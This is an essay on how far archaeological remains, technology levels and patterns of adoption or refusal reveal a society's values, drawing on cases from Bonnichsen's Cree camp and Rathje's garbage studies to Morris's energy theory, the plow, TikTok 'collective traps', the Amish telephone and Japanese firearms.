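Bonnichsen's main mistake was to infer that two families had lived at the camp. This was reasonable, because he had found two tent areas, two cooking areas and two refuse areas, which is what two families would leave behind. One family might also leave these remains if the older sons had their own tent and everyone moved across the camp to deal with a deer. He had not considered this, so he overestimated how strongly the remains favored two families. Someone who built on his reading might have admired how two Cree households shared a camp, when only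 one household lived there and its men worked in the coal mines during the week.

The mistakes don't follow Hawkes's order neatly. Confusing a hide-stretching strip with a snow goggle is a mistake about technique, which Hawkes considered the easiest thing to infer. Bonnichsen also wasn't working from objects alone, since he had visited other Cree camps and read studies of Cree life. He blamed himself for not using that knowledge systematically.

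Archaeologists have mostly cited Bonnichsen's experiment as a warning, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it, because he chose to write only about the interpretations that were wrong or incomplete. Many others were correct. He was evidently right, for example, that the occupants lived partly on money and partly by hunting.

Lucas and Olsen also question why Millie's memory should be the standard for judging Bonnichsen's interpretation. He consulted her only after he had finished interpreting the camp, and only on the questions that interested him. They note that the 171 finds are a detailed record of things she might never have thought to mention, such as the label from a pair of cowboy jeans and many brands of food. Millie is clearly a better source than the tent pegs on who slept in which tent, but the cans might well be more reliable than anyone's memory of how much soda the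 family drank in a month.

### Beer cans in Tucson

William Rathje, an archaeologist of the ancient Maya at the University of Arizona, spent years making comparisons of this second kind. From 1973 his Garbage Project sorted and recorded household refuse in Tucson, including some from neighborhoods where social scientists had interviewed residents. *From Tikal to Tucson*, a 1981 profile of Rathje, reports that people drank more beer than they said they did, and that the three census tracts with the lowest reported rates of beer drinking threw out the most beer cans per household.

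This comparison is between neighborhoods, not individuals. A tract with only a few beer drinkers could still throw out a lot of cans if those few drank heavily, and people in other tracts may have preferred bottles. Still, if everyone had answered accurately, it would be quite a coincidence for the same three tracts to rank last for beer drinking in the interviews and first for beer cans in the garbage.

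Refuse is also useful for measuring waste, which people may not notice or like to admit. *Food waste behavior in an urban population* reports that the project studied about 300 Tucson households in 1973 and 1974 and found that the average household wasted $80 to $100 worth of food a year, not counting what went down the drain. *Food for thought* (van der Werf, Seabrook and Gilliland, 2020) compared what households reported wasting with what they put out at the curb. The households reported wasting 6.63 portions of food a week and threw away 2,783 grams. Both figures could be right only if the average portion weighed about 420 grams, or nearly a pound. The researchers concluded that self-reports may underestimate waste, though it is hard to tell by how much because one measure is in portions and the other in grams.

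Studying garbage can also correct what people believe about their whole society. In 1988 an article in the *New York Times* named fast-food packaging as a major cause of the strain on waste disposal. In Rathje's data, such packaging made up less than a third of 1 percent of trash, while newspapers made up more than 14 percent.

But refuse is not always more accurate than what people say. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a study in which researchers collected 3,014 alcohol containers from the recycling bins of a residential center and estimated that they had held 14,103 standard drinks. This was slightly less than the residents reported drinking in a survey. The researchers thought residents had probably put some containers in the trash or got rid of them in other ways. Millie's camp contained plenty of tea and Fanta but no sign of alcohol, which may have a similar explanation, or the family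 may not have drunk any there.

Even a perfect count of beer cans would only show how much people drank. The interviews suggest that the heaviest-drinking parts of Tucson did see something wrong with beer, because people who understate their drinking probably think it would be better to drink less, or at least expect the interviewer to think so. An archaeologist with only the cans might conclude the opposite. Some of the drinkers may have been drinking mainly to keep up with their friends. Rathje said that he wanted to understand what the gap between people's words and their behavior meant, not to accuse them of reporting badly. That gap is evidence about values, and nobody could find it from the garbage alone.

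Bonnichsen and Rathje were therefore testing different things. Bonnichsen's mistakes were mostly about what objects were for and who had used them, and one conversation corrected him. Rathje counted objects whose use was obvious, and his counts showed that what people said could be wrong. An archaeologist studying a vanished people can still count objects whose use is obvious, but has nobody to correct mistakes about the rest. Most conclusions about values depend on knowing what objects were for.

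### Whose objects last

The objects that survive come disproportionately from people who could afford durable ones. The Great Pyramid at Giza, which King Khufu ordered as his tomb, has stood for about 4,500 years. Because it was enormously expensive and had little practical use, it is excellent evidence that whoever controlled Egypt's labor ranked the king's afterlife above nearly everything else that labor could have produced.

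The pyramid is weak evidence of what most Egyptians wanted. A king with enough control over labor could have built it whether or not his subjects shared his priorities. Suppose the chance of such a pyramid was 0.3 if most Egyptians agreed with him and 0.25 if they did not. Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 that most agreed should then raise it only to about 0.55. The laborers may have come out of devotion, for the food, or because officials gave them no choice, and the stones would look the same in each case. A ruler with more control over other people's work can build a bigger monument, but that monument is weaker evidence of what anyone else valued.

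Much of what ordinary Egyptians chose for themselves has disappeared, because they built their houses of mud brick and owned things made of wood, reeds and cloth. An observer who judges a society by what is still standing will give far more weight to the ruler's priorities than to those of ordinary people.

Written records can be even more lopsided. Prown cited the folklorist Henry Glassie's point that few people in history could write, and those who did were not typical, whereas everyone used objects. A course page at Brown University (2011) reports a similar argument by the archaeologist John Moreland that we can learn about peasants as well as elites from objects studied in the right context. The argument is more convincing for cooking pots than for royal tombs. An archaeologist who wants to know what Khufu's laborers cared about would do better to dig through their garbage to learn how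 they used their own scarce goods, although bones and pottery will have survived better than bread and clothes.

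## Whether a level of technology fixes a society's values

Khufu's laborers left so little behind that archaeologists have to infer their priorities from garbage. If technological determinism is right, and a society's technology largely fixes its values, then anyone who knows that the Egyptians lived by farming also knows roughly what most of them thought about kings, property and marriage, without having to interpret the pyramid.

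Karl Marx wrote the best-known sentence in this tradition in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), where he said that the hand-mill gives a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill gives one with an industrial capitalist. Scholars still argue about how literally he meant it. Twenty years later, in *Capital*, he remarked that someone could write a whole history of the inventions since 1830 that served only to arm employers against rebellious workers, a case in which the social conflict comes before the machine.

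The historian Lynn White Jr. made a similar argument about the stirrup in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He thought that stirrups let riders charge with a lance without falling off their horses, that Frankish rulers gave land to men who would fight this way, and that feudal society grew out of this arrangement. But other peoples had stirrups and did not become feudal, and White wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter." The economist Robert Heilbroner was similarly cautious in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" He thought machines shape society most where markets spread new technology and nobody has much power to steer it, which would make determinism truer of some periods than of others.

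### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford University, argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that humans have found three main ways to get energy, and that each strictly limits which kinds of societies can succeed. He argues that each kind of society then rewards certain values.

He measures energy in kilocalories per person per day. A person needs about 2,000 to stay alive, and anything above that can go into fires, buildings or transport. The philosopher John Danaher summarized the book for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. By his account, the most successful foraging societies captured about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day and the most successful farming societies about 30,000. Western industrial societies averaged more than 230,000 by the 1970s.

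These numbers are rough. The geoscientist Earl Cook made the first such estimates in 1971. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, complains that Cook gave no sources, though Morris's own figures for the last sixteen thousand years came out close to Cook's. The gaps between the stages are so wide that even large errors would not change their order.

Morris compares the three kinds of society on political hierarchy, wealth, gender and violence. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything.

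| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kcal | Up to about 30,000 kcal | More than 230,000 kcal (the West, 1970s) |
| Political hierarchy | Bad: people mock or shun anyone who tries to take charge | Good: some people are born to rule and others to obey | Bad, at least in theory |
| Wealth inequality | Bad (average Gini 0.25) | Good (average Gini 0.48) | Acceptable within limits (Gini of 0.25 to 0.35 most sustainable) |
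| Gender hierarchy | Men usually lead, but rules about sex are fairly relaxed | Steep, with great concern for women's fidelity | Bad, though old attitudes linger |
| Violence | Acceptable for settling some disputes | Mostly a matter for rulers | Almost never acceptable |

Morris traces each of these attitudes to how people got their energy. On gender, for example, he argues that men took over the outdoor work on farms, perhaps because of their greater upper-body strength. Farms could also feed more children, so women spent more of their adult lives raising them. Families now had land to pass on, which made them anxious about who had fathered the heirs. In industrial societies muscle power mattered less, contraception let people limit family size, and machines took over some of the housework.

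The evidence for the values is much weaker than the evidence for the energy. Danaher notes that archaeological remains usually don't reveal what people valued, that ancient writers were usually biased, and that the foragers whom anthropologists have studied had already met farmers and industrial societies. Some of the evidence is also about behavior, not values. Foragers who move camp often can't accumulate much, so we would expect them to have a low Gini coefficient even if they all wanted to be rich. Their treatment of ambitious men is better evidence. The Humanist's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review of the book, mentions the Hadza in Tanzania and the Paliyan in South India, who regularly mock such men to bring them down. People who lacked a chief only because they were too poor or too mobile would have no reason to do this.

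Some foragers also don't fit the pattern. Danaher mentions groups at Sungir in Russia and on the Pacific coast of North America that had marked differences in wealth, which Morris attributes to the unusual abundance of food where they lived. That is plausible, but it means that an observer who knows only that a people foraged can't be sure how they felt about wealth.

### How farmers might come to admire kings

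Morris's slogan is that "each age gets the thought it needs," and he has in mind a kind of natural selection. More energy supports a larger and denser population, and crowded people need new ways of organizing themselves. Different societies try different arrangements. Those whose values suit the new conditions tend to grow richer and win more wars, and the others copy them or disappear.

*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016) explains how farming could lead a society to value hierarchy. A forager who resents a bully can leave and camp elsewhere. Farmers have to stay near their fields and do better with a division of labor, which makes them easier to rule. Farming societies that taught people to respect rank could then coordinate more workers and soldiers than their neighbors, whether or not anyone understood that respect for rank had this effect.

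Morris describes his theory in two ways that don't quite match. He writes that energy capture determines values and dictates how people organize society. But in his reply to his critics, quoted in The Humanist, he denies that energy capture ever made anyone adopt hierarchy, and says only that societies that moved toward it reaped rewards. The reply fits the mechanism of selection much better. Selection can make a value common among the societies that last, but a particular society can still hold a different one, especially if it has weak neighbors or hasn't been farming for long.

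Selection also takes time. Morris begins his book with an old man he saw in 1982 in Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece, riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris concedes that this may have been a joke, but he classes the man's values as largely those of the farming phase. Greece already had buses and power stations, so someone who inferred values from the country's energy use would have been wrong about this man.

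A further difficulty is that competition between societies acts on what people do, whatever they privately think. A kingdom whose peasants obey out of fear may field as large an army as one whose peasants revere the king. The Humanist suggests that people who live under a monarch may profess loyalty only because it is expedient. Sincere belief probably makes obedience easier to secure, since a king whose subjects revere him needs fewer guards. Still, not every successful hierarchy is evidence that the people at the bottom approved of it.

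### What Morris's critics said

Richard Seaford, a scholar of ancient Greek literature and one of four critics whose replies appear in Morris's book, objected that classical Athens was both a farming society and a democracy. Pitetti's (2017) review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, largely sides with the critics and quotes Seaford's view that Athens challenges Morris's model rather than merely qualifying it. Morris treats Athens as an exception, explaining that its democracy included only a privileged group of men who owned land and slaves, and that the city was a trading port within a larger farming society.

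The point about slaves and women is fair, since Athens was hardly egalitarian by modern standards. But the point about trade concedes a lot, because if trade can change a city's politics this much, two peoples who both live on farmed grain can hold quite different values. Morris says that trading cities drew in extra energy from abroad, but Ranalli objects that Morris never explains how spices in Venice or cod in London would lead to a belief in equality. Ranalli thinks it more likely that a society of merchants leaves room for individual ambition and demands laws accountable to its citizens, regardless of how much energy it uses.

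The novelist Margaret Atwood noticed that Morris had left out herders, and he acknowledged the omission. Ranalli argues that it matters more than Morris allowed, because warrior herders became the ruling class in farming societies from Egypt to China. They favored hierarchy and violence far more than the farmers they ruled did, so a single farming society often had at least two sets of values. Ranalli also rejects Morris's claim that slavery was "functionally necessary" to farming societies, because not all of them practiced it.

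Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, found "a certain blandness" in Morris's picture of the world and got no sense from it of what it was like to live in any of these societies. Morris replied that all scholarship is reductionist and that the only question is how much reduction a given problem requires. This defense works for questions about broad patterns, because nobody can compare twenty thousand years of history without leaving almost everything out. But someone who wants to know what one particular society valued needs the details that Morris had to discard.

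Seaford also accused Morris of passing off the ideology of modern capitalism as a law of nature, because Morris assumes that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Morris dismissed the charge and compared critics of ideology to Dorothy looking for a wizard behind the curtain in Oz. The charge doesn't refute Morris, since a theory can suit the powerful and still be true. But his assumption about competition needs its own evidence. Without that assumption, he has no reason to expect farming peoples who never had to fight or outproduce their neighbors to end up with the same values.

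The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that real moral values exist, that moral progress is real, and that Morris was wrong to infer from his research that there are no such values. Morris could be wrong about this and still be right that technology predicts what people believe. But her objection does count against his conclusion that philosophers who look for a single best system of values are probably wasting their time. As Ranalli points out, a society organized like ancient Rome may be well placed to last for centuries, but that does little for the people it enslaves.

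Ranalli also objects that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment came before industry and helped to bring it about. If so, Morris may be right that fossil fuels and equality are correlated but have the causation partly backward. A history of three stages can't settle this, because industry arose only once and then spread. A better test would need a technology that many societies adopted and many others did not, and some reason for its adoption that was unrelated to their values.

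### The plow and women's work

The plow comes close to meeting these conditions. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that it had shaped the roles of men and women. Men and women can share work with hoes and digging sticks fairly evenly, but guiding a plow or controlling the animals that pull it takes upper-body and grip strength. Plow farming also needs less weeding, which women and children often did, and is hard to combine with looking after small children. Boserup thought that men in plow societies therefore came to dominate farm work, and that people came to believe a woman's natural place was in the home.

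The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They took data on plow use from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 ethnic groups, and matched the groups to the languages people speak today. This let them estimate what share of each country's population descends from plow users. They then compared countries, adjusting for differences such as income and climate.

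Women's labor force participation was roughly 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plow than where nobody's had. People with plow-using ancestors were also more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Ancestral plow use was less strongly associated with women's seats in parliament.

This comparison alone doesn't rule out reverse causation, because societies that already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plow. Alesina and his coauthors therefore looked at which crops the local soil and climate suited, since that doesn't depend on attitudes toward women. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from the plow than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of soil for them in a short time. Using only the differences in plow use that crop suitability predicted,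 the economists still found less equal gender roles among the descendants of plow users. The method assumes that crop suitability affected gender roles only through the plow. This is easier to believe because all of these crops are cereals, but nobody can prove it.

They also studied the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe. These children grew up in the same countries, with the same laws and machines, but those whose parents came from plow-using cultures held less egalitarian views about men and women. Families must have passed these views on, since few of the children could have had much experience with plows.

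The comparison among immigrants' children is good evidence that technology can influence values. It is also evidence against the identity claim, because people who now use the same technology can differ in their values if their ancestors used different technologies. An observer in Chicago could not detect these differences from the residents' cars and kitchens.

Later researchers have raised doubts about how much of the pattern is due to the plow. *Modern Gender Roles and Agricultural History* (2015), by Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Sandholt Jensen and Christian Volmar Skovsgaard, found that women's participation in the labor force is lower in societies with a longer history of agriculture, which suggests that farming itself may have mattered too. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly raised a statistical problem with research on the lasting effects of history.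 Neighboring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a study that treats them as independent can make a chance pattern look like solid evidence. Plow use is heavily clustered in Europe, North Africa and Asia, so this is a reasonable worry here. Comparing districts and ethnic groups within the same country reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Even if the effect is as large as the economists estimated, it doesn't allow anyone to read a particular society's values from its plows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 60 out of 100 plow societies and 45 out of 100 others, most people think men have a better claim to scarce jobs. An observer who knew nothing about a society's tools, and who thought the two kinds of society equally common, should put the chance that most of its people hold this belief at 52.5 percent. Finding a plow would raise the chance only to 60 percent,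 so an observer who always inferred the belief from the plow would be wrong 40 times out of 100. Researchers with data on many societies can easily detect a difference of this size, but it is of little use for interpreting a single society. Sweden, for instance, has a long history of plow farming and one of the highest rates of women's employment in the world.

### Rich countries with different values

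Morris looked at only a few values and suggested that critics might prove him wrong by looking at others. For recent decades, they can do this with the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its researchers have asked people around the world many of the same questions, on subjects such as religion, authority, work, divorce and trust in strangers.

Ronald Inglehart, who directed the survey, and Wayne Baker used its first three waves in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). They placed 65 societies, with about three quarters of the world's population, on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from a concern with economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, tolerance and trust.

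Economic development was strongly associated with both scales. Societies tended to become more secular as they industrialized, and more concerned with self-expression as work shifted from factories to services. This is roughly what Morris would expect, and it would be hard to explain if technology and wealth had no influence on what people value.

But the values of societies with similar economies still differed according to whether their heritage was Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist. The United States was one of the richest countries in the sample, but its values were much more traditional than those of other rich countries, especially on religion. Americans and Swedes had similar cars, telephones and hospitals but different religious views. Inglehart and Baker also found that people of different religions within one country usually differed less in their values than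 people in different countries. They concluded that a religious tradition can shape a whole national culture, which schools and the mass media then pass on even to people who don't belong to the religion.

A determinist might answer that countries need more time to catch up with their technology, much as the old man in Assiros did. If so, values should grow more alike as the same technologies spread. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. On the whole, values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. For example, Australians and Pakistanis once gave fairly similar answers about whether children should learn obedience, but then moved in opposite directions.

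Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar income per person tended to hold similar values throughout the forty years. Geography became a better predictor over time, as countries grew more like their neighbors and the world as a whole grew more varied. In the same period, mobile phones and the internet reached most of the world. If such devices fixed values, countries' average values should have converged.

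These surveys are an imperfect test. Income is only a rough stand-in for technology, and many of the countries whose values moved apart still differ greatly in how much energy they use. Translation can change a question's meaning, and people in some countries may be less willing to give an interviewer an unpopular answer. These problems don't account for the contrast between the United States and Sweden, which have about as similar technology as two countries ever do.

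Technology therefore constrains and influences a society's values but doesn't fix them. A people that carries everything it owns from camp to camp can't have a landed aristocracy, so it is unlikely to teach its children to revere one. If a society farmed, we can be somewhat confident that its members accepted more hierarchy than most foragers would have, although Athens shows that this inference can be badly wrong in a single case. Technology is least useful for inferring how the values of societies at the same stage differ, because people with nearly identical machines can disagree about religion, obedience and the place of women.

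## What adoption and refusal reveal

People's choices may be better evidence of their values than their country's level of technology is. If a commuter buys a car when they could have bought a bicycle or a train pass, an economist will usually infer that the commuter preferred the car. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses among the available options. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938 so that a theory of consumers would not have to rest on guesses about what they were thinking.

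It is reasonable to infer people's preferences from the technologies they adopt or refuse, but their choices show only how they ranked the options they had, and a world where the technology was never invented is almost never one of them. A commuter who buys a car in a city built for cars has shown a preference for driving in that city, but might still prefer a city built differently.

### When use counts as approval

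People's use of a technology is good evidence that they approve of it only if they have real alternatives and know what they are getting. Buyers of new cars in 1974 who disliked the seat-belt interlock had no such alternative. Parents who painted a nursery with lead paint in 1920 probably liked the color or the price, but we can't conclude that they ranked either above their children's health.

It also matters whether one person's choice makes other people's options worse. Suppose a group of friends moves its conversations to a new app. A friend who dislikes the app is free to refuse it, but she can no longer make plans with the group the way she did before. If she joins, she shows that she prefers the app to being left out, but she may still wish that nobody had installed it.

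This condition is easy to overlook because it can hold even when everyone's judgment is sound. The friend may be well informed and have excellent self-control, and joining may be her best option.

### A device that everyone uses and nobody wants

A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem precisely. Each number measures how well off one person is, given what that person and everyone else do.

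| | Nobody else uses the device | Everybody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| This person uses it | 1 | −2 |
| This person abstains | 0 | −5 |

Each person gets 0 if nobody uses the device and −2 if everybody does. Somebody will still start using it, because a lone user gets 1. Once everybody uses it, nobody will give it up, because anyone who does so alone drops to −5.

Suppose the payoffs change steadily as the device spreads, and let x be the share of other people who use it. A user gets 1 − 3x and an abstainer gets −5x, so using the device is always better than abstaining, by 1 + 2x. Everyone therefore adopts it and ends up with −2, though they all had 0 before it existed.

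Everybody uses the device, but each person would pay up to 2 for a world in which nobody had it. Each would also demand at least 3 to give it up alone, since that means going from −2 to −5. An economist who looked only at these people's choices would think the device a great success, but the payment of 3 measures how bad it is to be the only person without it. This is a collective trap, in which each person uses a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did.

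The payoff to a lone user affects what we can infer from the order in which people adopt. If a lone user gets −1 instead of 1, a user's payoff becomes −1 − x, and using the device is better than abstaining only when more than a quarter of other people already use it. Such a device would never catch on unless some people with different tastes liked it enough to start. Early adopters are therefore more likely than late ones to value a product for its own sake.

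The change also affects how people could quit. In the original game, if everyone agreed to quit, each person would gain by secretly starting again, so the group would have to enforce the agreement. With the altered number, the agreement would hold without enforcement as long as no more than a quarter of the group broke it.

### Paying to be rid of TikTok

Whether a real product is a trap depends on what people would choose for everyone if they could. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues gave more than 1,000 students at American colleges that choice for TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

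The economists first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They used a standard method for getting honest answers. Suppose a student's choices show that she would deactivate for $40 but not for less. The experimenters later pick an amount at random. If it is $40 or more, she can deactivate and receive that amount. If it is less, she keeps her account and gets nothing. Her answer affects whether there is a deal but not how much she receives. Overstating her figure could therefore only make her miss a deal she would have liked, and understating it could only commit her to one she would regret.

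The students then valued their accounts again on the assumption that the experimenters were also asking all the other participants at their university to quit. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants including themselves to deactivate. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these results:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
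|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Nonusers who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
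| All participants who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The average TikTok user resembled the people in the game, who wanted 3 to quit alone and would have paid 2 for everyone to quit. The drop from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The change from wanting $39 to paying $24 is surprising, because it means that many users thought they would be better off if the app disappeared from campus.

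The results for Instagram are less clear. The average user would have paid to remove it, but only 46 percent put a negative value on it, so the average must depend on some students disliking it a lot. For TikTok, 60 percent of users put a negative value on it but only 33 percent would prefer a world without it, perhaps because the payments concerned only four weeks on one campus. A student might welcome a month's break from TikTok without wanting to abolish it. How many people count as trapped depends on which of these questions we ask.

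When the economists asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted deactivated, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 40 percent of TikTok users and 76 percent of Instagram users gave as their main reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

One reason for caution is that students may not have believed a mass deactivation would happen, because it required the experimenters to recruit two-thirds of the students at their university. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that participants put the chance of a mass Instagram deactivation at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so disbelief probably did not cause the result.

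Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or of friends who stare at their phones. To check this, the economists repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued these positively even when the choice covered everyone, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without them. This is good evidence that the wording of the questions did not bias people toward negative answers. It is weaker evidence against the explanation about friends and their phones, because few people worry that their friends spend too much time on map apps. Some students may have wanted TikTok gone for their classmates' good, or for the sake of better conversation, without feeling trapped themselves. Their answers would still show a gap between using TikTok and approving of it.

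A student who gave up TikTok for four weeks could still use Instagram, so a wish to remove one app may partly reflect a preference for another. College students also aren't typical of all users. Bursztyn and his coauthors expect similar effects in other groups, but probably of a different size.

They also ran surveys suggesting that traps occur elsewhere. Of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44 percent would have preferred a world without any of those brands. Of iPhone owners, 91 percent would prefer that Apple release a new model every other year instead of every year. These questions were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did. Still, the answers suggest that good sales don't always show that customers are glad a product exists.

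### Armies and orders

Countries can also be trapped into adopting technology they dislike. If two neighboring kingdoms both think guns are a cruel and cowardly way to fight, each may still buy them, because a kingdom with only swords could lose a war to one with guns. According to Kirkus Reviews, the writer Noel Perrin noted that Europeans turned against firearms too, having seen that they killed more people faster and made the individual fighter less important, but that the backlash failed. Europe's arsenals are therefore weak evidence that Europeans approved of guns. Weapons that a state kept after its rivals had given them up are better evidence of approval.

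A ruler can produce the same ambiguity without any foreign rival. In 1633 Tadatoshi Hosokawa, lord of the Kumamoto domain in southern Japan, ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and village headmen to carry long ones as well. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, adds that Hosokawa penalized people who went without. The villagers had to carry swords whether they were proud of them or thought them a nuisance, so a traveler could not have told how they felt just by seeing them armed.

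### The Amish and the telephone

In all these cases, people could choose only for themselves or had the choice made for them. The Old Order Amish, a Christian group known for its horse-drawn buggies, decide together which technologies their members may own. Their decision about the telephone is well documented for a community that keeps few written records.

Telephone service reached Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1879. Farmers in the surrounding county strung their own lines from fence post to fence post, typically with four to six neighbors on each (Umble 2003, *Sinful Network or Divine Service*). Some Old Order Amish families put phones in their homes, and at first the church did nothing about it. Miller (2011), in *Technological Prudence*, says about a decade passed before any congregation formally banned them.

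The Lancaster Amish disconnected their phones in 1910 after a quarrel over gossip. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of two women who were talking on the phone about a third, who was on the same line and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and by his account the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them.

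The leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, led to dealings with outsiders, and encouraged pride and individualism. Umble connects these objections with *Gelassenheit*, an old Anabaptist ideal of yielding to God, the church and tradition. Old Order people expressed their faith through a way of life that included visiting one another at home, and the telephone threatened to replace those visits.

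It is less clear how much say ordinary members had. The Old Order man credits the bishops and ministers. Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes a more democratic procedure among the Amish today. Each church district of roughly sixteen to twenty households reviews its rules twice a year, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the district, but he manages the agenda and can speed up or delay a change.

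Some members would not give up their phones. About a fifth of the church left in 1910 and formed a new group. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* calls this group the Peachey church, and it later became part of the Beachy Amish. The size of the split is not a reliable measure of what members thought about telephones. The Beachys themselves attribute the split mainly to their refusal to practice shunning, the avoidance of people the church has cast out. Those who stayed may also have had many reasons, including their families.

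The ban did not last in its original form. Phones were useful in emergencies, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. By 1950 most Old Order districts allowed members to own a telephone if several families shared it and kept it away from the house. When Kevin Miller asked Moses, a church member in his early twenties, why phones couldn't be in the home, Moses answered, "If you walk a quarter mile, you don't use it as much." A young woman named Nancy said that the phone itself wasn't wrong, but that there was more quietness without one.

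Where the Amish keep the phone is better evidence of their values than whether they have one. A telephone works as well in a kitchen as in a shed, so efficiency can't explain why they keep it in a shed. They evidently valued quiet homes and face-to-face company more than convenience, but not more than being able to call for help. Nolt explains that the Amish often distinguish between using a technology and owning it, because someone who has to borrow a phone or hire a driver still depends on other people.

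The neighboring Old Order Mennonites shared much of this outlook but adopted a different rule. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones, but in 1907 his district banned them only for the clergy, after its eldest and most conservative deacon pleaded with him to avoid a split in the church. This concession suggests that Martin cared more about keeping his church together than about keeping phones out of its members' houses. An outsider who counted phones might instead conclude that Mennonites cared less than the Amish about keeping the world at a distance, but the concession is weaker evidence for that.

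### Amistics

In his novel *Seveneves* (2015), Neal Stephenson uses the word "Amistics," after the Amish, for the choices that cultures make about which technologies to let into their lives. The New Atlantis article *Why We Need Amistics for AI* argues that communities should make such choices about AI. It also emphasizes the novel's claim that all cultures do this, though often without realizing that they have made a collective choice.

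Describing adoption and refusal as a culture's choices draws attention to the technologies that people could have had but didn't want. But it also obscures the difference between a church that meets to discuss telephones and a campus where everyone has TikTok. Each student chose to install the app, but nobody asked the students as a group whether they wanted it on campus. Calling the combined result of their individual choices a collective choice implies that they approved of it, which many of them denied when economists asked.

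### Did Japan give up the gun?

The best-known story of a whole country refusing a technology comes from Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that the Japanese, who had some of the world's best firearms by 1575, turned away from them after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. A passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation shows that the story appealed to him because he thought Japan's example should encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons.

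The historian Richard Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed Perrin's story but could not see how it proved, as Perrin claimed, that an economy without growth is compatible with prosperity. According to Enomoto's summary of their work, Japanese historians later rejected the story itself because neither historical facts nor the archives support it.

In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order villagers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. Historians now think the order was mainly a way of marking off warriors from everyone else. Officials concentrated on who could carry swords, and they often let villagers keep guns for hunting and for killing animals that damaged crops. Local records from the following centuries include many such guns:

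- In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641.
- In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 firearms, while the warriors had 200.
- On Shiiba mountain in 1745, 955 households had 436 firearms. By 1836 the number of guns had grown to 586.

These figures are from particular places and don't add up to a national total. But a people that had rejected guns would not have kept nearly one for every two households on Shiiba mountain. Events just after the Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638, when villagers fought their lords with guns, don't support Perrin's case either. One lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels. His replacement, whom the central government appointed, gave them back in 1639.

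The counts don't refute the separate claim that Japan made little effort to improve its guns in this period. But the country was mostly at peace and had no urgent need for better guns than its neighbors', so we would expect little progress even if nobody objected to firearms.

People mostly refused to shoot one another. Enomoto reports that villagers often brought guns to later protests but fired them only as signals, and that lords generally avoided using guns against villagers. One village took a gun away from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone it trusted. An archaeologist who dug up the guns could not detect this restraint from them. The restraint may also reflect fear as well as values, because in 1610 the government had threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water.

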